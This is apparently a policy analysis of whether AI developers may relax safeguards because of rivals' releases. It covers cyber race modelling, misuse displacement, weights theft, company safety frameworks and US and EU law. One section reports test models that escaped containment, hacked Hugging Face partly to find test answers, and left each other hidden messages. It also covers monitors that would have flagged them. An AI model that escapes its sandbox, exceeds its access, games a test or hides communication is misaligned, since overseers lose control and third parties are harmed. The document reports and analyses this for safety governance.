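In their model, an AI lab chooses when to release a new AI model, and a defender then races to fix software flaws before an attacker exploits them. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then take about nine weeks to install the patch everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write working attack code, or work backwards from the patch once the defender has shipped it. Each side tries one step a week, and the AI model it uses determines its chance of success.

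The time a side needs is the sum of the average waits at each step. If a step has a 25% chance of success each week, for example, the average wait is 1/0.25 = 4 weeks. With the chances that Landolt and colleagues assign to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the two times are:

- Attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = about 7 weeks
- Defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = about 10 weeks

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch ships. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's preparation time rises to about 12 weeks (1/0.22 + 1/0.14), and the patch usually ships first.

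The result depends on the gap between the attacker's and defender's models. Giving both sides progressively better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changes the defender's losses. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone cuts the frequency to 0.26 and the losses by more than a quarter. In the main example, the best length for the defender's head start is 24 weeks.

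The weekly chances are the study's weakest part. Landolt and colleagues had five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different security expert, estimate them from test results rather than observing them in real attacks. A head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials that varied these estimates, so the general finding is more reliable than the figure of 24 weeks.

Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work, but their model suggests what a rival's release would do. If a rival gave everyone an equally capable model in the fifth week, attackers would have the higher chances of success from then on, and delaying the developer's own release any further would not reduce net risk. A release in the twentieth week would do less damage, because the defender would probably have shipped its patches by then. If the rival's model were only as good as Opus 4.6, attackers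 would be no better off. A developer that wants to end a head start early therefore needs to know how the rival's model compares with the one attackers already have, and how much of the repair work remains.

### Accidents that grow with the number of users

Accident risks are harms from models behaving in ways nobody intended. Williams and colleagues include bad health advice, help with suicide and the worsening of delusions among them. They expect such harm to increase as more people are exposed to unsafe models.

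Suppose a developer's chatbot has 100 million users and, without a safeguard, one user in five million dies each year after following its health advice. That is 20 deaths a year, of which a safeguard would prevent 15. A rival then launches an equally unsafe chatbot that attracts 50 million people who had never used one. Another ten people die each year, so the total without the safeguard rises from 20 to 30. The developer's safeguard still prevents 15 deaths a year, whether we count own-undertaking risk or total societal risk, because people who get sound advice from one chatbot have no reason to seek bad advice from another.

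If the rival instead takes 20 million of the developer's existing users, the total stays at 20 deaths. The developer's own-undertaking risk falls to 16, and its safeguard prevents 12. The benefit is smaller, but it is again the same on both readings. By taking users, a rival's release could make a safeguard grossly disproportionate only if too few users remained for the safeguard's benefit to justify its cost.

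Some people may leave because of the safeguard itself. A user who believes in a conspiracy may prefer a chatbot that agrees, and someone who is refused information about suicide methods may ask a different model. In those cases the harm moves to the rival much as misuse does, even though nobody intends to hurt another person. If a tenth of the 15 people whom the safeguard would have saved died after moving to the rival, the safeguard would prevent 13.5 deaths on net. To claim that much more of the benefit is lost, a developer would need evidence of how many vulnerable users leave and what happens to them.

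Open-weight models can spread accidents more widely than a single product does. Tse and colleagues point out that many applications may rest on a few open models, so one flaw can cause failures in all of them. They also report that adapting a model can weaken its safety training, even when the person adapting it means no harm. If a hospital's appointment system used such a model and gave patients dangerous advice, this would add to total societal risk without making the developer's chatbot any safer.

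### Loss of control and a developer's own tests

A developer can harm outsiders with a model it never releases. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, in large part to find answers to the test.

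The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) lists the attack as an AI incident because the models' malfunction led directly to it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day before OpenAI announced its role in the breach, it had disclosed another failure, in which a model awaiting release escaped its isolated test environment and posted on the software site GitHub.

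A rival's release would not have made Hugging Face safer. If another company had published an equally capable model without safeguards the day before, OpenAI's models would still have been taking the same test behind the same weak barriers. If that company had tested its model just as carelessly, Hugging Face might have suffered two break-ins. A stronger barrier around OpenAI's tests would have prevented OpenAI's break-in whether or not a rival had released a model, so it would have reduced own-undertaking risk and total societal risk by almost the same amount.

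The incident also gives an unusually clear idea of what the missing safeguards could have done. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. In later trials of the same kind of test, the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made with hindsight, and it had improved the monitors specifically to recognise this kind of behaviour, so a different failure might be harder to catch.

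Better protection takes computing power and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. A developer could argue that such burdens are grossly disproportionate to the danger from its own tests, but a rival's products wouldn't affect the size of that danger.

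OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as its own. That forecast could support the claim that attackers blocked by a misuse filter will soon be able to use another model. But it also means that more companies will be running tests from which a model could escape.

The models' behaviour is also relevant to Williams and colleagues' suggestion that escaped models might help one another. OpenAI's models were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for each other, shared what they had discovered and divided up the work. At least two different models took part, both from OpenAI. Nobody has shown that models from competing developers would cooperate in this way. If they would, a rival's careless testing would make it more important for a developer to contain its own models.

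This type of harm fits a health and safety duty most easily, because it doesn't depend on what a stranger chooses to do. During a test, the developer chooses the task, the computers and the barriers. The Hugging Face break-in damaged computer systems, so it would probably not have counted as a risk to anyone's health or safety, but a similar break-in at a hospital could have.

### Theft of model weights

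A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model indefinitely without the developer's filters or monitoring. Protecting the weights is expensive because the developer has to guard against its own staff as well as hackers.

Protecting a developer's model weights can become less valuable when an equally capable open-weight model is available, because would-be thieves can download that model for free. If they stop trying to steal the developer's weights, harm through stolen copies becomes less likely, so own-undertaking risk falls along with the benefit of protecting the weights. If someone steals the weights anyway, the thief can do little that the open model wouldn't have allowed. Google DeepMind's safety framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, applies this reasoning by allowing the company to adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different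 from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

When a rival's model is closed but poorly secured, a thief still has to steal weights from someone. Strong protection at one company may then send the thief to the other, as a misuse filter does with attackers. The rival's release lowers the net risk reduction but leaves the developer's own-undertaking risk unchanged unless thieves already prefer the easier target.

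The argument from an open model is weaker for a developer's newest model, the one most worth stealing, because open models lag by six months to a year and it usually has no open equivalent yet. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group said it wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen ways to get in, all of which failed. It may not have wanted the weights themselves, but its efforts suggest that open models had not satisfied the demand for the newest closed ones.

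Even an older model may be worth protecting. If attackers can find weaknesses in closed models by studying similar open ones, they would probably learn more about a developer's newer models by studying a stolen copy of an older one. The same security system may also protect several generations of models, in which case relaxing it for one would expose the rest.

Protecting the weights doesn't stop rivals from copying a model by training their own on its answers. The reseller networks in Anthropic's post served companies that do this with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during one such campaign, by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This kind of copying can make protecting the weights less valuable even before a rival releases anything. It also makes control over accounts more valuable, so a developer that spends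 less on protecting weights may need to spend more on controlling accounts.

### Three checks on a rival's model

A developer that wants to lower a safeguard because of a rival must show that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues found no company framework that explained how to do this. If a developer were 80% sure of each point and its errors were unrelated, it would be only about 51% sure of all three, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. But the errors may well be related, because competitive pressure could lead a company to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors', as Williams and colleagues warn.

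The danger in assessing a rival's capability is overestimating it. The rival's published results may exaggerate its model's abilities, or come from tests that aren't comparable with the developer's own. Zhang adds that developers often don't make clear what sort of attacker their tests represent. Results for a trained biologist with a laboratory are weak evidence of whether a model helps a novice.

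Developers struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework, so it tightened its controls while it continued testing. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Both companies treated doubt about their own models as a reason for more protection. A developer that isn't sure a rival's model is as dangerous as its own likewise has no basis for lowering its safeguards.

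Even so, outsiders can help most with this check. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model directly, and independent evaluators now publish results for some closed ones. Landolt and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Claude Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network break-in from start to finish. OpenAI and Anthropic have also evaluated each other's models. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger as saying that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. For this check, the developer needs to show danger, so such tests can suffice if they resemble the misuse that its own safeguard is meant to prevent.

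A developer risks underestimating a rival's safeguards if it judges them only by the model's answers. Even if a closed model gives a tester a harmful answer, the rival may read its logs later, close the account and alert the police. It may keep these measures secret so that attackers can't plan around them. Two companies can also reach similar levels of safety by different methods, so the absence of a particular filter is weak evidence that the rival is less safe.

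The Hugging Face incident shows that such judgments are hard even for people inside the company. In late May, an OpenAI team saw signs that models were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July did not understand the significance of those signs. Outsiders learned of the gaps in OpenAI's protection only after those gaps had contributed to a break-in, so a competitor examining the public product in June would have had no reason to suspect them.

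Open-weight models are easier to judge because the developer can assume that determined attackers will remove any refusals. Leaving harmful topics out of the training data is a safeguard that is harder to remove, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that it prevents misuse more robustly. A tester would find that the model lacks the knowledge rather than refusing to share it, so its dangerous capability would be lower in the first check. A developer also has to consider the modified versions in circulation, which may be more dangerous than the original.

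The result of this check can go out of date. The maker of a closed model can repair its safeguards or withdraw the model the next day, and a developer that had lowered its own safeguards in response would then have the weakest ones in the market. A comparison with an open-weight model stays valid for longer, because nobody can recall the model once people have copied it.

To judge the effect on total risk, even a developer with perfect knowledge of both models would need to decide how much extra harm counts as meaningful and estimate what its blocked users would do. It would consider the three conditions for misuse and, for accidents, the number of users. Outside evaluations help least with this check because they measure what models can do, not what people do with them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes how hard it is to track the spread, use and effects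 of open-weight models, which many blocked attackers would probably turn to.

Companies could better estimate how many banned users switch to another model by comparing their records. According to Axios, OpenAI recognised that an actor described in an Anthropic threat report was one it had already disrupted. If developers regularly matched banned accounts, with suitable protection for innocent users, they could count how many reappeared on another company's service. The count would be a lower limit, because it would miss people who had moved to a private copy of an open model. Developers would also have to find out how much harm the people who switched went on to do.

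## Comparisons with rivals in company frameworks and AI laws

The rules on whether a frontier AI developer may weaken a safeguard because of a rival are mostly in safety frameworks that the companies wrote themselves. Williams and colleagues found that six developers left room for comparison with rivals: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to manage severe risks or to publish how they do so, and a New York law will follow in January 2027. All three give companies considerable freedom to choose what they compare a model with.

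### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose 1% of novices who tried to make a certain pathogen with the tools of 2021 would succeed. Companies then release five models, one after another, and each raises the success rate by one percentage point over the best model before it. A developer treats a model as dangerous if it adds three percentage points or more.

With a fixed 2021 baseline, the third model adds three percentage points and counts as dangerous, as do the fourth and fifth. If the baseline moves to include the models already on the market, each model adds one point and none counts as dangerous, although the success rate has risen from 1% to 6%.

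A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. To test against it, a developer needs volunteers who work without today's AI models, and the comparison becomes more artificial each year. A fixed baseline also can't show how much a safeguard would reduce total societal risk, because that depends on what else attackers can use now if the safeguard blocks them.

A company can therefore use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a moving one to decide what to do about it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could replace the rare specialists whom a team would otherwise need to design a new biological or chemical weapon. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its *Preparedness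 Framework* of April 2025 uses that baseline to define when a model gives novices too much help with biological weapons, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 uses it again. An attacker in Anthropic's comparison already has a capable chatbot, so the same new model would seem to add somewhat less than it would against OpenAI's baseline.

Neither company's fixed baseline changes when a rival releases a model. Rivals matter only under clauses in other parts of the same documents.

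### Anthropic's exception for emergencies, and then for competitors

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. It allowed one exception involving other developers. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially if, say, a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would publish its reasons as far as possible. A commercial rival with no misuse filter would have fallen far short of that description.

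In October 2024, Anthropic added a much wider exception in a footnote, which it kept in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The policy then set Capability Thresholds, levels of ability that triggered Required Safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its Required Safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" in that case. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

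This is the total-risk reading, and it assumes its own conclusion. Anthropic inferred from the rival's behaviour that its own contribution would be small, and did not promise to check, although the contribution also depends on whether attackers know of the rival's model and can use it. Anthropic also set no minimum, so nothing in the footnote would have stopped it from going below the rival's level.

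But the footnote was attached to the clause on changing the policy. To lower the safeguards, the board would have had to approve an amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Until then, if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place even temporarily, it would withdraw the model from use and, if the failure was in security, delete the weights.

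### The ecosystem as the measure

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3. The introduction to version 3.4, which took effect in July, describes the earlier policy as a commitment to make the absolute risk from Anthropic's models acceptable whatever other frontier developers did. Anthropic now holds that what matters from society's perspective is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

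The description of the old policy omits the footnote, which took other developers into account. The change was still large, because reasoning that Anthropic had reserved for an exception now shaped the whole document.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies do not. The distinction matters less for help with known biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, including misuse filters at least as robust as its original ones, and expects to meet the industry recommendation as well. The developer in the opening case would therefore keep its filter under version 3.4, whereas the 2025 footnote might have let it drop the filter.

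The difference is much wider for models that could automate research. For these, the recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing its weights will make anyone, even a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in these practices, but says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

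### When Anthropic must explain a marginal risk argument

Version 3.4 defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

This is looser than the marginal contribution calculated earlier, which requires an estimate of total societal risk with and without the model. It also depends on the word "unavoidably". If a rival has dropped its filter partly because Anthropic's is weak, the rival's risk depends partly on what Anthropic does. Two developers could each call the other's risk unavoidable and both leave their models unguarded.

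Anthropic publishes a Risk Report assessing all its main models every three to six months. It must add disclosures to its next report if it judges that AI systems like its own, taken across the industry, impose a high absolute risk, and if it justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis. It must then explain what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also give the benefits of keeping its models available or advancing further, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

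The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve these reports. If marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report.

An argument can therefore be important enough to require disclosure but not a board vote. The policy gives no test for whether a role is major or an industry-wide risk is high, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret it. Anthropic also doesn't have to estimate how many blocked attackers would switch models, or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under the procedure, Anthropic must disclose its reasoning, which outsiders can then criticise, but there is no limit on what that reasoning may justify.

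Anthropic promises that in every report it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add relatively little to the combined risk from all developers' models.

### What Anthropic means by absolute risk

Anthropic uses "absolute risk" in two senses. Version 3.4 describes it as the risk left over after Anthropic's safeguards, which is close to own-undertaking risk. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, it means the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. Marginal risk in the same report is the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems.

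The two-developer example from the hospital calculations shows how this differs from the other measures. Developers A and B have half the attackers each, every blocked attacker tries the other model once, and an unguarded rival always lets the attack succeed. B has no safeguard. The figures for A, in deaths a year, are:

| Measure | A has no safeguard | A blocks 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own-undertaking risk | 5 | 0.5 |
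| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 |
| Risk if every developer behaved like A | 10 | 1.9 |

The last row is useful because it shows the effect of a safeguard that works only if others adopt it too. A's marginal contribution is zero whatever A does, but the hypothetical figure falls by 8.1 deaths when A installs its filter. The hypothetical figure also always counts the whole industry, so unlike own-undertaking risk, it does not shrink when the industry divides into more companies. Its weakness is that it describes an imaginary world, and in the real one ten people still die as long as B has no safeguard.

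An ALARP judgment could not simply use the 8.1 figure as the benefit of A's filter, because A alone does not produce that result. But the figure is more informative than either of the other two for testing whether a company's practices would be acceptable as a general standard.

### When Anthropic would delay for its rivals, or match them

An appendix to version 3.4 contains commitments that depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

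| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
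| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The last of these commitments lets a rival's conduct raise the standard. This goes further than HSE, which does not hold every business to the standards of a few demanding employers.

None of the three situations covers a race in which a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a developer is most likely to argue that its own safeguards are pointless. The appendix contains no commitment to delay in that case, although Anthropic added in April 2026 that it may pause in other circumstances and says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Both commitments to delay also require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so neither applies if Anthropic can't tell how safe its rivals are.

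### The automated-research threshold and what followed

These clauses began to matter in practice in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the automated-research threshold, based on its overall pace of progress and the future models it expects rather than on its current models.

A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The second condition requires that Anthropic observes or expects at least a doubling in the pace of improvement, that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

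Like comparisons with rivals' models, the doubling test depends on the choice of baseline. Anthropic compares the pace of progress both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. Suppose the fastest past pace was two units a year, but progress without AI would by now have slowed to one. A pace of 2.5 units would be more than double what was expected without AI but well short of double the past record, so it would not meet the threshold. Anthropic revised this part of the policy in July so that it would not count cases in which AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

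It is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. The determination rests on future models. Zinner notes that the day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The appendix also covers models that the company will imminently develop, so the commitments could already apply.

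Even then, Anthropic would need evidence that it has a clear lead or that every relevant competitor has strong safety measures. In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive described US frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The promise to delay while in the lead is therefore unlikely to bind Anthropic for long, if at all.

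Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and that more reports would follow. It has not changed the policy in response; its policy page of 2 December still listed version 3.4 as current.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows human intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

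Anthropic has not said that it took these steps because it had met the threshold. It described the delay as proactive, and no known commitment in the appendix required the delay. But the delay shows that a company whose policy refers to the whole ecosystem may still accept a burden that its competitors have not.

The essay gives a clearer example of the difference between what Anthropic asks of the industry and what it does alone. Nolan reports that Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a waiting period of 14 days. The own-undertaking reading does not easily explain why the wait should be four to six times longer when other companies have to wait too. The difference makes sense if much of the benefit of waiting disappears when competitors do not wait.

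Amodei also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he co-founded Anthropic on the theory that, by setting an example others copy, it could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company. In this report's terms, Anthropic's marginal contribution to risk would be negative. Even if that is true, it describes the whole company's effect and doesn't show that any particular safeguard is unnecessary.

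### Whether a Risk Report has relied on marginal risk

Anthropic had published two Risk Reports under version 3 by the end of November 2026, and it does not appear to have relied on a marginal risk argument in either. In February it described both marginal and absolute risk for each type of threat as a matter of routine. It rated the risk from sabotage by its models and from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Because it rated none of the risks high, it did not need to excuse them by pointing to competitors.

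Anthropic justified its continued work partly by its benefits, concluding that its development and deployment passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company able to do useful things, including safety research and informing the public. This argument concerns benefits rather than rivals' risks, though it also depends on Anthropic staying competitive.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report again covered both absolute and marginal risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis of it for security specialists, found that two of the four ratings had worsened but none was above "low". One of the ratings changed after Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its misuse filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

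METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the automated-research threshold.

The next report, due by about February 2027, will be a better test. If Anthropic then judges that systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry and still goes ahead, it will have to say whether its rivals are part of the reason.

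### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI put its clause on rivals in the main text of the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
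- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic give the same justification, that stricter measures might not meaningfully reduce total risk in the ecosystem. OpenAI's version is more demanding than Anthropic's 2025 footnote because it requires assessing the effect on total risk and sets a floor.

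The floor set by comparison with rivals may be very low. In the hospital example, the developer accounts for half the misuse and its filter blocks 90% of the harm, but attackers cause 80% of the blocked harm anyway by using the rival, which has no filter. Total deaths are 9.1 a year. If the developer weakened its filter until it blocked only 10%, it would still be more protective than the rival. Its own-undertaking risk would rise from 0.5 to 4.5 deaths a year, and total deaths would rise from 9.1 to 9.9.

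The answer then depends on whether 0.8 extra deaths is a "meaningful" increase, a term the framework does not define. The hospital figures only illustrate how the conditions work together, because OpenAI reserves "severe harm" for much larger disasters, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At that scale, even a small proportional increase could be thousands of times larger than the one in the example.

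The fourth condition would also limit a downward spiral between two companies that both adopted the clause. Each could rely on the other's weaker safeguards only while it remained more protective itself, so at most one of them could do so at any time. The condition would not stop both from weakening their safeguards in response to a third company that had none.

OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so its use of the clause should be visible. No such acknowledgement is publicly known. The conditions described here come from the 2025 text, and the clause may have changed since then, as reports of a rewritten framework appeared in August 2026.

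### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The other four companies published new or revised frameworks in February 2025, and each introduced the comparison with rivals at a different point. The table shows their approaches as of that month, since companies revise these documents often.

| Company | What it compared its model with | What the comparison could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with weaker security, and the protocols of other developers | How well it protects weights, and whether it follows its own protocols |
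| Meta | Whatever else could make the same catastrophe possible | Whether the model belongs in the highest risk category |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models | Its overall assessment of the model's risk |
| Amazon | Other publicly available research or tools | Whether the model has reached a dangerous capability |

Google DeepMind's comparison of security levels applies to the protection of weights. The company also presented its safeguards more broadly as recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that they would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones. Whether it adopts them might therefore depend on whether the others do. Anthropic took much the same position a year later, but added disclosure rules.

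Meta's wording made a model's classification depend most on rivals' models. Meta said it would class a model as "critical", and stop developing it, if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the danger. If two companies have models that could each guide a novice through making the same pathogen, neither model uniquely enables the attack, because the novice could use the other. As with the two fires, each developer can cite the other's model, so neither model counts as critical even though both are dangerous.

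Read literally, the wording also left a gap below that category. Meta's next level, "high", was for models that give significant help towards a catastrophe without making it possible. A model that made a catastrophe possible, but not uniquely, would fit neither description, though Meta presumably intended to treat it as at least high-risk.

Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with what was already publicly available when measuring uplift, the extra ability that a model gives an attacker. Amazon's threshold for biological and similar weapons was material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", enough for a non-expert to produce and use such a weapon reliably. This baseline changes whenever a competitor releases a model if "tools" includes rivals' chatbots, but only slowly if it means search engines and laboratory software. Microsoft avoided this ambiguity by naming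 open-weight models. It treated the comparison as one part of a wider assessment, so a small uplift would not necessarily decide the result.

A developer that uses OpenAI's clause admits that its model is dangerous and explains why it is relaxing its safeguards. If a developer's definition of danger already takes rivals into account, it may never have to admit this, because its framework won't classify the model as dangerous.

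### California and New York

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

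The legislature's definition does not depend on whether another company's model would have contributed just as much. If an attacker used one developer's model to make a weapon that killed 60 people, the risk would not fall outside the definition just because a rival's model would have worked equally well. In this respect the definition resembles the own-undertaking reading.

It excludes a risk that comes from information publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are general-purpose models trained on broad data, so they include rivals' chatbots and open-weight models. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a public website, but not a competitor's model, to show that a risk doesn't count.

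This baseline changes as people publish new information, but a rival cannot change it simply by releasing a model. The release might still change it indirectly. If someone used an unguarded chatbot to write a guide to making a toxin and posted it online, the web page would arguably count as a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't apply when a developer's model carries out a cyberattack itself, even if instructions for the attack are easy to find.

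SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and decide on safeguards. It does not require them to keep catastrophic risk below any level or to reduce it as low as reasonably practicable, so the definition matters less than it would in a law that limited risk. The law also does not forbid a clause like OpenAI's or Anthropic's in that framework.

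Once a company has published a framework, however, it must comply with it. If the framework has no exception for what rivals do, a developer would break the law by dropping a promised filter the day after a competitor's release. It would have to change the framework and, if the change is material, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. A company that described its own risk as low when it meant low compared with its rivals' could violate that rule.

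New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The version of its *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (RAISE Act) that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have had to decide whether a risk was still unreasonable when a rival already offered the same capability, which is similar to the question in an ALARP judgment.

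The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the Act largely into line with California's law, including in how it defines catastrophic risk. From January 2027, New York will also rely mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. Neither state's law will therefore require a court to choose between the two readings, though a developer's own framework might.

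### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. The Act defines these capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so whether a developer owes this duty depends partly on its rivals. A rival's progress can work in a developer's favour, because a model that meets this definition one year may not meet it the next. The Act limits this effect by presuming that any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power has high-impact capabilities.

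The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how providers can meet the duty. Signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed, and Meta has refused.

Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. They choose the criteria themselves, usually as levels of capability, and must justify them and leave a safety margin. If the risks are unacceptable, they must take measures that can include withholding the model or withdrawing it from the market.

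The phrase "stemming from the model" suggests that the relevant risk is the developer's own. A signatory that judged its model's risk high, but went ahead because competitors' models were equally dangerous, would struggle to call that risk acceptable under the Code. It could try to write the comparison into its criteria, which the Code doesn't expressly rule out, but it would have to defend those criteria to the European Commission. The Commission could ask why competitors' dangerous models make the signatory's own acceptable.

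The Code lets a signatory do less testing if it shows that its model is at least about as safe as a reference model whose risks have already been found acceptable. The signatory must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, so it can seldom use a competitor's closed model. The railway test GAMAB works in a similar way, but its main problem in AI is that a developer could choose the most dangerous rival as its standard, which the Code doesn't allow.

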